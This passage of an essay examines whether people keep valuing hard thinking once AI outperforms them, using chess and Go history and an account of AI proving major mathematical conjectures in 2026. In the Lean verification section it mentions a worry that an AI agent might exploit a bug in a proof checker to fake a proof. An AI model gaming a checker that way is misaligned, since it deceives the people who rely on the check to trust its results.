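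Evidence about life without work could test the proposal for a leisure culture. Unemployed people are a poor guide, since they usually lose income and status as well as purpose. A better study would follow people who have a secure income and stop working by choice, and would record whether they are still learning difficult things ten years later. Bostrom discusses historical precedents for a leisure culture, but any such cases concern only shallow redundancy. A retired teacher, for example, still has to exercise to stay fit, and her grandchildren may still need help with their homework. Nobody has lived in a world where no effort was useful, so the closest evidence comes from single activities, such as chess, where machines have long been better than people and people can choose whether to continue.

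## What happened to chess and Go after machines won

Chess players have lived with machines that can beat the world champion since 1997, and Go players since 2016. Both groups have had years to give up, so the two games provide the longest-running evidence on whether people keep thinking, and keep valuing thinking, once machines do it better.

### The defeats of 1997 and 2016

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in May 1997. The win fulfilled Simon's chess prediction thirty years late, and it did not require the full human intelligence that Hofstadter once thought a champion program would need. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) attributes the win largely to hardware that could calculate 200 million moves a second. The second game astonished Kasparov so much that he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly 20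 years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*.

Go players expected to stay ahead of machines for longer. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. The game has far too many possibilities for a program to win by searching as Deep Blue did. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean who was then one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Lee later learned that scientists had thought such a program was another decade away (Lee (2024), in *8 years later*).

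The most famous moment came in the second game, when AlphaGo played a move that its engineers estimated a human would choose one time in 10,000. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes, went on to lose, and said the move had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative. One of the engineers called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean (2026) broadly agrees in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. Hofstadter had been upset by the same combination of apparent creativity and simplicity in EMI.

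An updated AlphaGo then won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals (Fortune, 2017) and beat the world's top player, Ke Jie of China, 3–0. Ke said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Within months, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing itself, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185, on a scale where no human has passed 3,900. The rating formula implies that the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

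### Who still plays

Chess has plainly survived Deep Blue's victory in 1997, although nobody has a reliable count of the world's players that year. Chess.com, the largest website for playing it, opened ten years later and announced its 100-millionth registered member in December 2022. Many of those accounts are idle, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many of the newcomers, but millions of people still took up the game knowing that a phone could beat the world champion.

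They would also rather watch people than machines. In *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a Go teacher estimates that at most a few hundred people watch the yearly computer chess championship live, although the programs play far better than anyone in a human tournament.

The standard of human chess has risen as well. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster, the highest title, at 15 in 1958, and nobody younger managed it until 1991. By 2024 the record was 12 years and 4 months. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million moves by elite players with the choices of the best engines and found fairly steady improvement over four decades. Only the youngest of the top players improved sharply in the late 1990s, when strong engines and the internet reached ordinary homes. The neural-network engines that arrived in the late 2010s have made no significant difference to the best players so far.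 Such a smooth trend is hard to credit entirely to machines, but the best players clearly kept trying.

Professional Go, which is concentrated in China, South Korea and Japan, has also continued. The dataset Beheim used contains about 2,350 high-level games between humans a year for 1992 to 2015, and about 3,700 a year for 2016 to mid-2024. Fuller records may explain some of the rise, but Beheim also finds that the international Go community is larger than ever. In Japan, the prize for the Honinbo, the country's oldest title, fell from 28 million yen to 8.5 million in 2024. The cut is poor evidence of AI's effect on Go, because a newspaper sponsors the title and Japanese newspapers have been losing readers for years.

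### Lee Sedol's retirement

Lee's first reaction to his defeat was that he must study more. He retired in November 2019, at 36, and told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Gwern's *‘AlphaGo’ directory* lists the interview under the headline "Go Master Lee Says He Quits".

This is a loss of comparative standing, possible only because Lee counted machines in the ranking. Most professionals evidently don't count them, or don't mind ranking below them. Lee also describes a different loss in The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*. He says Go used to be a search for the best path, but after AlphaGo "it became a game with a predetermined answer", and playing it is now mostly a matter of how closely one studies AI. That complaint is about final value and resembles Hampshire's fear that machines will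 have made every discovery first.

Strictly, Go always had a predetermined answer, since perfect play exists whether or not anyone knows it. Machines haven't found it, and the game designer Frank Lantz points out in *Go Lives* that the full solution may be beyond any physically possible computer. The 89–11 result shows how far one earlier machine was from perfect play. But Lee's point doesn't depend on a perfect machine. A player who wonders about a move can now look up a better one than any human would find, and that may be enough to spoil the game for someone who loved being at its frontier.

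Lee's more recent remarks are warmer. At an event in September 2026, he said Go had shown that human ability rises quickly as people understand and learn from AI, and he called the gap between himself and the current number one, Shin Jinseo, the difference between heaven and earth (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). In July he had said that AI widened the gaps between professionals because the strongest players use it best, according to *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026) in the South Korean daily 서울신문.

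### Seventy years of professional moves

The most detailed study of how Go players changed is *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). It scored 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. The scores came from KataGo, a free program much stronger than any human. In each position, KataGo picked its own best move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 54 per cent of the time and the human's 51, the human's move scores 97.

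They measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the collection had played before, and subtracting that move's number from 60. A game that first departs from earlier games at move 10 scores 50, and earlier departures score higher. The score tends to fall over the decades because the stock of past games keeps growing.

Quality was nearly flat for 66 years and then rose steeply after 2016. Novelty, which had been drifting down as expected, jumped. The regression by Shin and colleagues gives the following averages, in percentage points of winning chance, with ordinary moves before AlphaGo set at zero:

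| | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

Before machines won at Go, a professional's first new move in a game was about 0.6 of a point worse than an ordinary move. Afterwards, it was only about 0.1 worse. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI prompted players to explore, and that exploring improved their play. But each game has only one first new move, so although that move improved nearly twice as much as an ordinary one, it directly accounts for only about 3 per cent of the improvement over 60 moves.

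Shin and colleagues tested whether players had merely memorised the machine's moves. When they removed the roughly 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point 99 per cent of games have left every known sequence, and it rose in replies to opponents who had just departed from the machine's line. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the record, as if those games had come before AlphaGo. The jump in novelty hardly changed, so players were not simply repeating sequences from those games.

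These tests rule out the crudest copying but could miss subtler copying. Players learn local patterns, often confined to one corner, and can reuse them in games that differ everywhere else. Beheim gives an example of two games, from 1916 and 2017, that contain the same five-move sequence at different points. A professional at move 30 may therefore face a board nobody has seen before and still be following a corner sequence learned from KataGo.

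In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, thinks the data show only a minimal effect on human performance. *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* argues that all the improvement comes before move 60, where players can reproduce what they have memorised, and none comes in the middle game, where most games are decided. One reader replied that the opening may be where AI's lessons are easiest for people to use. Both explanations fit the figures. Researchers could test them by showing professionals unfamiliar middle-game positions and asking them to explain their choices, which would measure understanding more directly than the quality of their moves does.

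There is better evidence that AI caused the improvement, whatever its nature. Bilalić and colleagues describe another study by Shin's group, which found that South Korean players serving in the army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

### Copying and sameness

Top Go professionals now spend hours a day with AI. Shin Jinseo spends more than ten, and 37.5 per cent of his moves match its recommendations, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (羊城晚报, 2026). Fanatical Futurist (2026) describes players training to reproduce AI's moves even when they don't understand the purpose, and some players complain that this has drained the game of creativity.

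Go openings had already become more alike before AlphaGo. Beheim examined 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and counted how many different openings were effectively in use, judging by the first two moves. Diversity reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo. It rose moderately when the new programs arrived, and the mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018 before settling down again. Beheim links the long decline to players joining a few very large communities, where everyone soon hears about a good move and drops the alternatives.

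Two moves are a coarse measure, and players may have become more alike later in the game. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often from 2017 onwards, when such programs became public. That fits Shin and colleagues' findings if players left old sequences early to play moves learned from the machine.

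Beheim also offers some comfort to anyone discouraged by Ke Jie's remark. AlphaGo Zero learned without seeing any human games, yet it arrived at the main families of openings that people had settled on during the twentieth century. Chess players saw the same thing happen with AlphaZero, a related program. Human players had been making many mistakes, but centuries of argument had led them to roughly the right openings.

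People may still be able to learn some of the ideas machines use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses but people don't. In a small trial, four leading grandmasters got better at solving positions built around such ideas after studying examples. Shin Jinseo aims higher in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, where he says that a brilliant move is no longer one the AI recommends, and that "a true myosu, must surpass even the AI's calculations".

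In July 2026 Shin Jinseo played KataGo in a three-game match with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. He lost the first game after KataGo's third move upset all his preparation, then won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed, called that margin absurd, since a comparable program beats professionals about 90 per cent of the time at the same handicap. In the second game Shin got through a complicated corner sequence with answers he had memorised from KataGo. The organisers had also turned down the settings that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games. The match does not show that humans are catching up with machines on equal terms, but it drew keen interest even though everyone knew KataGo was stronger.

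Participation figures can hide a loss of practice, because they include games in which people let a program do their thinking. *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, written by a teacher who worked for an online Go school, estimates that half the students in the school's practice league used AI in at least one game and one in ten did so habitually, although the league had no prizes or ratings. Most of them were curious, lazy or afraid of looking incompetent. When they got stuck, they would glance at the program already running on a second screen and play its move. The teacher was shocked that they still felt in control and believed they were improving. These are one person's estimates from one school, and they concern beginners and amateurs more than professionals.

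### Centaur chess

The year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov tried centaur chess, in which a person and a computer choose moves together. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in the first such match, in León, Spain, a month after beating him 4–0 without computers. The computers caught both men's tactical mistakes, which took away much of Kasparov's advantage.

In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a chess tournament that admitted any combination of people and computers. They used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. They were skilled at analyzing a position with several programs and deciding which analysis to trust. Eight years after a machine beat the world champion, a person working with a machine could still do better than the machine alone. Economists call this complementarity, and for years people cited the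 result as a model for office work with AI.

As chess engines improved during the 2010s, people playing with their help contributed less, and by the end of the decade few experts believed that a person could help a top engine in a game at normal speed. The change can't be dated to a single match. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, nearly all games between the leading players now end in draws, so any small human contribution would be hard to see in the results.

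A chess player can stop improving on an engine's play without getting any worse herself. Suppose she overrules her engine ten times in a game, and each correct override raises the team's chance of winning by 2 percentage points while each wrong one lowers it by 2. If six of the ten are correct, she adds 4 points overall. A few years later she plays just as well, but the engine has stopped making most of the mistakes she used to catch. Now only three of her ten overrides are correct, and together they lower the team's chance by 8 points. She would do best to accept every move, and the team would then be no better than the engine alone.

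In Go, people can still make a real contribution in a few cases, by finding errors in the best programs. Morse says that KataGo still misreads some very complicated positions, and that its volunteers are delighted when somebody finds one, because they can train the program on it. As they do, fewer errors remain for people to find.

People could improve on a chess engine's play because of the particular mistakes engines made, so chess is weak evidence of how long such partnerships will last in other fields. The human and the engine in a centaur team see the same board, but a doctor may know things about a patient that nobody has entered into the computer. She could remain useful to a program that reasons better than she does for as long as it lacks that information.

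### Whether other fields will follow

People often cite the survival of chess as reassurance that the rest of human thought will survive too. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, the software engineer Fernando Borretti calls this one of the few interesting ways people console themselves about AI, but he objects that chess is self-contained. Nobody needs the games of two superhuman engines to understand planetary orbits or how a drug binds to a protein. Mathematics is the best language people have for such things, so a better mathematician is materially useful in a way that a better chess engine is not. He argues that firms will therefore lose to their competitors if they insist on having humans understand each result.

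Borretti is right about instrumental value and price. Chess professionals are paid by spectators, sponsors and pupils who want human chess, which a stronger engine does not provide. Someone who needs a drug wants one that works, whether a person or a machine discovered it. The survival of chess is therefore no evidence that anyone will keep paying people to discover drugs, or that people will be useful at it.

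Chess is evidence about the final value of thinking, meaning its worth for its own sake. Tens of millions of people find it worthwhile to think hard about positions that a phone could resolve in a second, and Borretti's point about usefulness gives no reason why a person could not feel the same about a theorem. The analogy therefore supports the hope that people can still find difficult thought worth doing. It is a poor forecast of whether anyone else will need the results, because chess had hardly any instrumental value to lose.

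Borretti's second objection does bear on practice. He still writes code for pleasure, but people who used to discuss programming languages now discuss how to manage AI agents. He wonders whether anybody would use a new language if he designed one. He thinks very few people can keep up an activity for long on enjoyment alone.

Chess players have avoided this partly because they can keep machines out of their tournaments. A tournament loses nothing by banning engines, since no one needed the better moves. A medical journal that refused correct results because a machine had found them would withhold knowledge from patients. Useful fields could set up separate clubs and contests for unaided work, but their main institutions can't exclude machines with so little loss. Sailing and horse riding survived as pastimes after their use in transport ended, but with far fewer people than once depended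 on them.

Researchers could test whether human thinking still has instrumental value in a field by having a machine work alone on some problems and with an expert on others, recording each time the expert overrules it. If the results are no worse without the expert, year after year and on problems that matter, then experts no longer improve the machine's work in that field, as happened in chess.

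Evidence on final value has to come from fields where people are no longer needed. Researchers could adapt the test of Bostrom's leisure culture to experts in those fields, counting the hours they spend on hard problems without help. They would also need to see whether young people still take up the subject, since people with thirty years in it may continue out of habit. The comparison should separate those who came for the pleasure of the work from those who came to be useful, because chess has attracted mainly the first kind. It should also run for a long time. Chess.com launched a decade after Deep Blue, so a count of chess players in 1999 would have poorly predicted what followed. Mathematics is the first useful field where such a study is becoming possible.

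## What happened to mathematics when AI began proving its great conjectures

Mathematicians had their equivalent of the AlphaGo match in 2026, spread over about six months. djbinder (2026) makes this comparison in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* but adds that Go players can keep competing with one another however strong the machines become, whereas mathematics is cumulative and a theorem stays proved. Even if mathematicians hold contests without computers, the Riemann hypothesis won't become an open question again.

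### From May to November

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge is one unit from four others. If the spacing shrinks to 1/5, that number rises to twelve, because a point three steps across and four steps up is also exactly one unit away. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than these grids, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points.

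On 20 May an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample, which Quanta Magazine calls the first historically significant proof by AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. OpenAI had e-mailed the proof to the mathematician Will Sawin at the start of a weekend. Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture* reports that he thought about it all weekend and by Monday had decided to write up an improved version.

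In July, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture while working with the company's model Claude Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The conjecture was that if a map uses polynomial formulas to move every point of a space, and stretches or shrinks small volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then polynomial formulas can also reverse it.

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances, three of them on problems posed by Erdős. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that AI models were dramatically changing how people do mathematical research. Some researchers found this batch more painful than earlier results. Yuen (2026) wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he had not heard of the Jacobian conjecture before its refutation, but the new list included a problem he had spent a couple of years on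 as a graduate student, which had led to some of his proudest work.

AI then solved its first Millennium Prize problem on 8 September. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, found that the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Two days later Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 people at Berkeley, many of them students, that they might be graduating into a profession that would no longer exist. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), the audience interrupted him with angry questions on every slide.

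OpenAI published results on hundreds of problems at once on 6 October. One was the first proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a whole strip where they might have been. These zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude.

The two results on the zeta function set different limits on the error in the standard estimate of how many primes there are up to a given size. For primes with 80 digits or fewer, of which there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷, the October theorem limits the error to about 10⁷⁰ and the Riemann hypothesis limits it to about 10⁴⁰, ignoring some smaller factors. Before October, nobody could prove either type of limit. Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of the October theorem as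 "complete science fiction".

### How many problems AI has solved

In October, OpenAI published 722 papers and, as TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* explains, sorted them into 372 groups, each about one open problem. This is why some accounts of the release mention 372 results and others over 700 files. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks the release down further. Where the paper gives percentages, the table converts them into approximate numbers.

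| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Papers published | 722 |
| Problems the papers address | 372 |
| Problems OpenAI listed as fully solved | about 234 |
| Problems solved only in special cases | about 100 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 |

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers and repaired 14 the next day because of sign errors, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). By late November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, so the papers without one deserve more caution.

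The price had also fallen. Aaronson had estimated that the computing for the Navier–Stokes solution cost $15 million or more. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average October result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That figure leaves out failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost the same, the company spent nearly eleven times as much per result, or about $1,000 to $11,000. Some results, including the one on the zeta function, took far more computing than the average. Even so, a person who solves a problem for free because no company would pay to run a model on it is in a much weaker position than she was in September.

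djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked when each was resolved. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before December, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. The recent rate is about 70 times the earlier average, or higher.

Counting mentions avoids having to judge which problems are important, but it measures attention more than depth. Mathematicians mention the Riemann hypothesis so often partly because many of their theorems assume it. The method may also undercount older solutions, since a problem solved in 1995 has had little time to attract mentions as an open one. If a list includes both a conjecture and a generalisation of it, one proof can count twice. None of these effects seems large enough to explain a 70-fold difference.

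ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead asked AI models to judge which of two problems mattered more, over many pairs. Leech and colleagues found apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 problems in the October release. The models that ranked the problems may share biases with the models that solved them, but both lists indicate that AI has solved important problems as well as obscure ones.

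### Limits that did not last

Several people tried during the year to identify the limits of AI in mathematics. In May, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* argued that the unit distance result was impressive but not a radical break with earlier progress. In July, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has made Lean his career project, told Fortune that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof because models fill gaps with plausible-sounding padding. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released its 166-page Navier–Stokes solution, which passed Lean's proof check.

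In August Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, judged that AI's results so far were of limited kinds. His view had some merit at the time, because the famous results of May and July were both counterexamples. One was an arrangement of points with more unit distances than the conjecture allowed, and the other was a map that polynomials cannot reverse. Even the September result exhibits one badly behaved flow. Someone could have concluded that AI was better at finding strange objects than at proving that something holds in every case.

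The October release made that view outdated. Only 21 per cent of its results were counterexamples, and its leading theorems covered all zeros of the zeta function or all efficient algorithms for a problem. Looking at a longer period, djbinder similarly found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

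So far, all these results answer questions that people had already asked, and in October the model had no published results for about nine out of ten of the problems OpenAI gave it. These limits are a weak basis for predicting what next year's models will be unable to do.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of October's proofs is a detailed example of how people come to understand what a machine has proved. Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, as a doctoral student. It concerns long lists of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in arithmetic that wraps round at some number p, as a clock does at 12.

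If all the equations can be true together, finding a solution is easy. You guess a value for one variable, use the equations to work out the others, and try another guess if you reach a contradiction. Now suppose that at best 99 per cent can be true together. A bad equation passes its error on to everything you work out from it, and you don't know which ones are bad. Khot conjectured that it is then NP-hard to satisfy even 1 per cent of them, meaning that any efficient method for doing so would also solve thousands of other problems for which no efficient method is known. (Random guessing makes one equation in p true, so p has to be larger than 100 for this to be a challenge.)

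If Khot's conjecture is true, it limits how closely efficient algorithms can be guaranteed to approach the best solution to many problems. One such problem is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and if Khot is right, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more.

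Dor Minzer of MIT had worked on related questions for seven years when, on 11 September, friends began texting him rumours that OpenAI had a proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). He and two doctoral students had already proved a weaker statement but were still writing it up. Three days later they posted 95 pages, with a first-page note saying that the mathematics was complete but the paper was not yet in the state they wanted. OpenAI's stronger theorem came out on 6 October.

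The AI's result came as a Lean proof and a paper that hardly anyone could read. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture since about 2009, tried to read the paper that night. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), published some of the texts she sent him. She wrote that the paper read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics", that it cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used, and that the citations were often irrelevant. She called the central construction "some alien craziness" and thought the paper was impossible to read without AI help.

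In such a proof, a computer scientist shows how to turn any instance of a known hard problem into a list of equations, then proves completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the original problem has a solution, some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations. Soundness means that if it has no solution, no choice of values satisfies even 1 per cent. The equations test whether the variables contain a correctly encoded solution, and with a good code, an attempt to fake one violates nearly every equation.

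Earlier attempts had relied mainly on two codes, the Hadamard code and the Long Code, and researchers had got stuck with both. The Hadamard code replaces a k-bit message with the answers to 2ᵏ simple questions about it, such as whether the first and fourth bits differ. The Long Code replaces the message with the answers to every possible yes-or-no question about it. For a five-bit message, the Hadamard code has 32 entries and the Long Code has more than four billion.

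The AI's paper used a code that Moshkovitz did not recognise, and the claims about that code were scattered through the paper. On the first night, she asked GPT-6 Astra, a publicly available OpenAI model, for the completeness and soundness statements for one component, which it pieced together from different parts of the text. She then spent essentially all her time on the proof for several weeks, while on sabbatical at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Khot, Minzer and Johan Håstad, another leading figure in the field, studied it with her, and they continued to use Astra. By the end of October, Aaronson (2026) thought she probably understood the proof as well as anyone.

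In the last week of October she gave two whiteboard talks on it at the institute, and on 4 November she lectured in Austin to nearly 200 people, in person and online. The lecture was planned for two hours and took three. She explained what the conjecture says, how a proof has to be organised, exactly where the attempts with the Long Code and the Hadamard code had failed, and how the new code, which is built on a tree, avoids both problems. She had also planned to sketch the soundness analysis but did not get to it.

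By then "alien craziness" had become "Hadamard with a noise test", and specialists could tell from the new name which familiar object to start from. Moshkovitz could clearly explain most of the proof, and she had picked out two ingredients that could be useful elsewhere: a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one, and a trick for bounding a probability. A harder test will be whether she or anyone else can adapt the new code to a different problem.

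On 6 October, people had conclusive evidence that the conjecture was true, but no one could explain why. In less than a month, several of the world's best-qualified readers, using an AI model that could navigate the text, worked out most of the explanation. Their work made the theorem no more certain, but it gave people the kind of understanding that Thurston thought mathematicians exist to provide.

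The gap resulted partly from how OpenAI published. A month later, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence announced an AI proof of a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, which implies that quantum computers have no enormous advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. The start-up had obtained the proof from an internal Claude model and told Aaronson several weeks in advance. By the time he wrote about it, experts had read and understood it, and four of them had produced what he called a "beautiful-looking exposition". Waiting a few weeks and involving experts can therefore help people understand a proof by the time it is public, though this is harder to do for 372 problems at once.

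If each paper in the release needed one expert for four weeks, the whole release would take about 30 working years, which is not much for a profession with tens of thousands of members. But few people are qualified to read any particular paper, and they will probably face another before they finish. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list. He said the paper would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

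Other readers found the contents less alien. Roman Sauer, also writing for Proofs and Prompts, has a trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He recognised the trick, and two papers that use it, in solutions to two completely different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". A mathematician who recognises her own idea in a machine's proof has a starting point for understanding it that others lack.

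### Seventeen million lines of Lean

In June 2026 the number theorist Michael Harris said that mathematicians dread a million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Five months later they got a proof that was 17.4 million lines long.

Alpöge released only the code and a four-page note. He explained that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. At ten pages per working day, reading that much would take a hundred years. The proof also draws on most of the number theory of the last half-century, according to a number theorist Torres cites, so no single reader is likely to know all the background.

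Yet the community accepted it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how, following four criteria that Buzzard had set out the week before:

1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
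3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar-looking one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
4. The proof has to be valid. Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, examined every step.

The last check had become more important during the year. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's checker and competing checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug to "prove" something instead of doing the work. He has never seen one do that without being asked, but he wrote a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and it was ready just in time for the Riemann hypothesis.

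On the same day as Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, a conventional proof written by hand. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. People could read the proof, but that did not guarantee that it was correct, whereas Lean could certify a text that no person will ever read in full.

Harris's mathematicians presumably dreaded a proof they could learn nothing from. The result itself was presumably not what worried them, since nearly all of them already believed the hypothesis, and many theorems that assume it now hold without conditions. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. He also notes that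 October's weaker theorem already had most of the consequences for number theory. If so, much of what people still wanted from a full proof was insight, which the release doesn't yet provide.

Buzzard's test of understanding is whether an idea will "fit in your brain", so that you could work the result out again from it. It is unknown whether the 17.4 million lines of the Riemann code contain an idea that would fit. The Unique Games proof contained one, or at least enough of one to fill a three-hour lecture. Much of the Riemann code may be routine steps or background that Mathlib lacked, in which case the new argument could be much shorter than the file. But the proof could also have hundreds of separate ideas and no short summary, and number theorists would then know that the hypothesis is true in the way people know that a very long sum is right.

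The proof was at least partly a human achievement. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took months of repeated, expert guidance, whereas OpenAI's model produced most of its October results from a single prompt. Alpöge is closer to Chloe, who directed her search competently for three months, than to Ana, who pasted in a question.

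### What mathematicians have asked for

Mathematicians have issued several collective statements about AI, including the Leiden Declaration and the Fields medallists' *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The day after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) complained that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and called the release of so many files a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. It wants mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding.

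The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, includes Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. It asks AI companies to make their methods public and to fund verification. According to AHM, the group first advised companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on internal models at all.

OpenAI says it drew on AGMAI's recommendations, while AHM accuses it of ignoring their central premise. Both claims can be true, because a company can take advice on how to publish results after rejecting advice not to produce them. OpenAI followed the publication advice only in part. It disclosed how much computing it had used and how many problems it had tried, and it promised to fund workshops on understanding the results. But it published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results,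 which leaves readers with little information about how the model found the other proofs.

Aaronson calls it "totally untenable" to insist that nobody should spoil mathematicians' fun by solving their problems with AI. He thinks anyone may solve a problem, even a hated corporation. He adds that such a rule would be impossible to enforce once every AI subscriber has the same abilities, and that he has seen no argument that it would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers. In response to the complaint that nobody asked for this work, he imagines G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan.

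He is right that nobody owns an open problem. Minzer had no claim on the Unique Games Conjecture, despite his years of work on it. But this doesn't answer the part of AHM's complaint that concerns how OpenAI published. Ramanujan sent Hardy a few pages of results, whereas publishing 722 barely readable papers in a day leaves other people a great deal of work, and the freedom to solve a problem doesn't include a right to their time. Aaronson accepts much of this, since he wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better and to keep human understanding at the centre of the field.

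AHM's boycott could also work against its own goal. An OpenAI model helped Moshkovitz understand the proof. If the boycott covers OpenAI's products, mathematicians would have to use another company's model or leave papers like this one unread for much longer. Boycotting only the companies' research projects, and not their tools, would avoid this and still put some pressure on companies that need experts to guide their models.

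AGMAI's request for money is probably the most practical. Checking and explaining proofs takes experts' time, which companies save by publishing early and can afford to pay for. A company could also hold back each result until it came with an explanation by someone who understood it, as happened with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. But researchers already trying to prove the same theorem would then spend longer on a problem that a machine had secretly solved.

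### Work that people can still improve

Siegel distinguishes AI that people can still improve on from AI that they cannot. This difference matters more to the usefulness of human mathematicians than whether a machine reached a theorem first. In May people clearly could still improve on AI's work. Sawin took only a weekend to find a way to improve the model's result on unit distances, and others had improved it substantially within weeks. Chess was at the same stage in 2005, when people could still improve on an engine's play.

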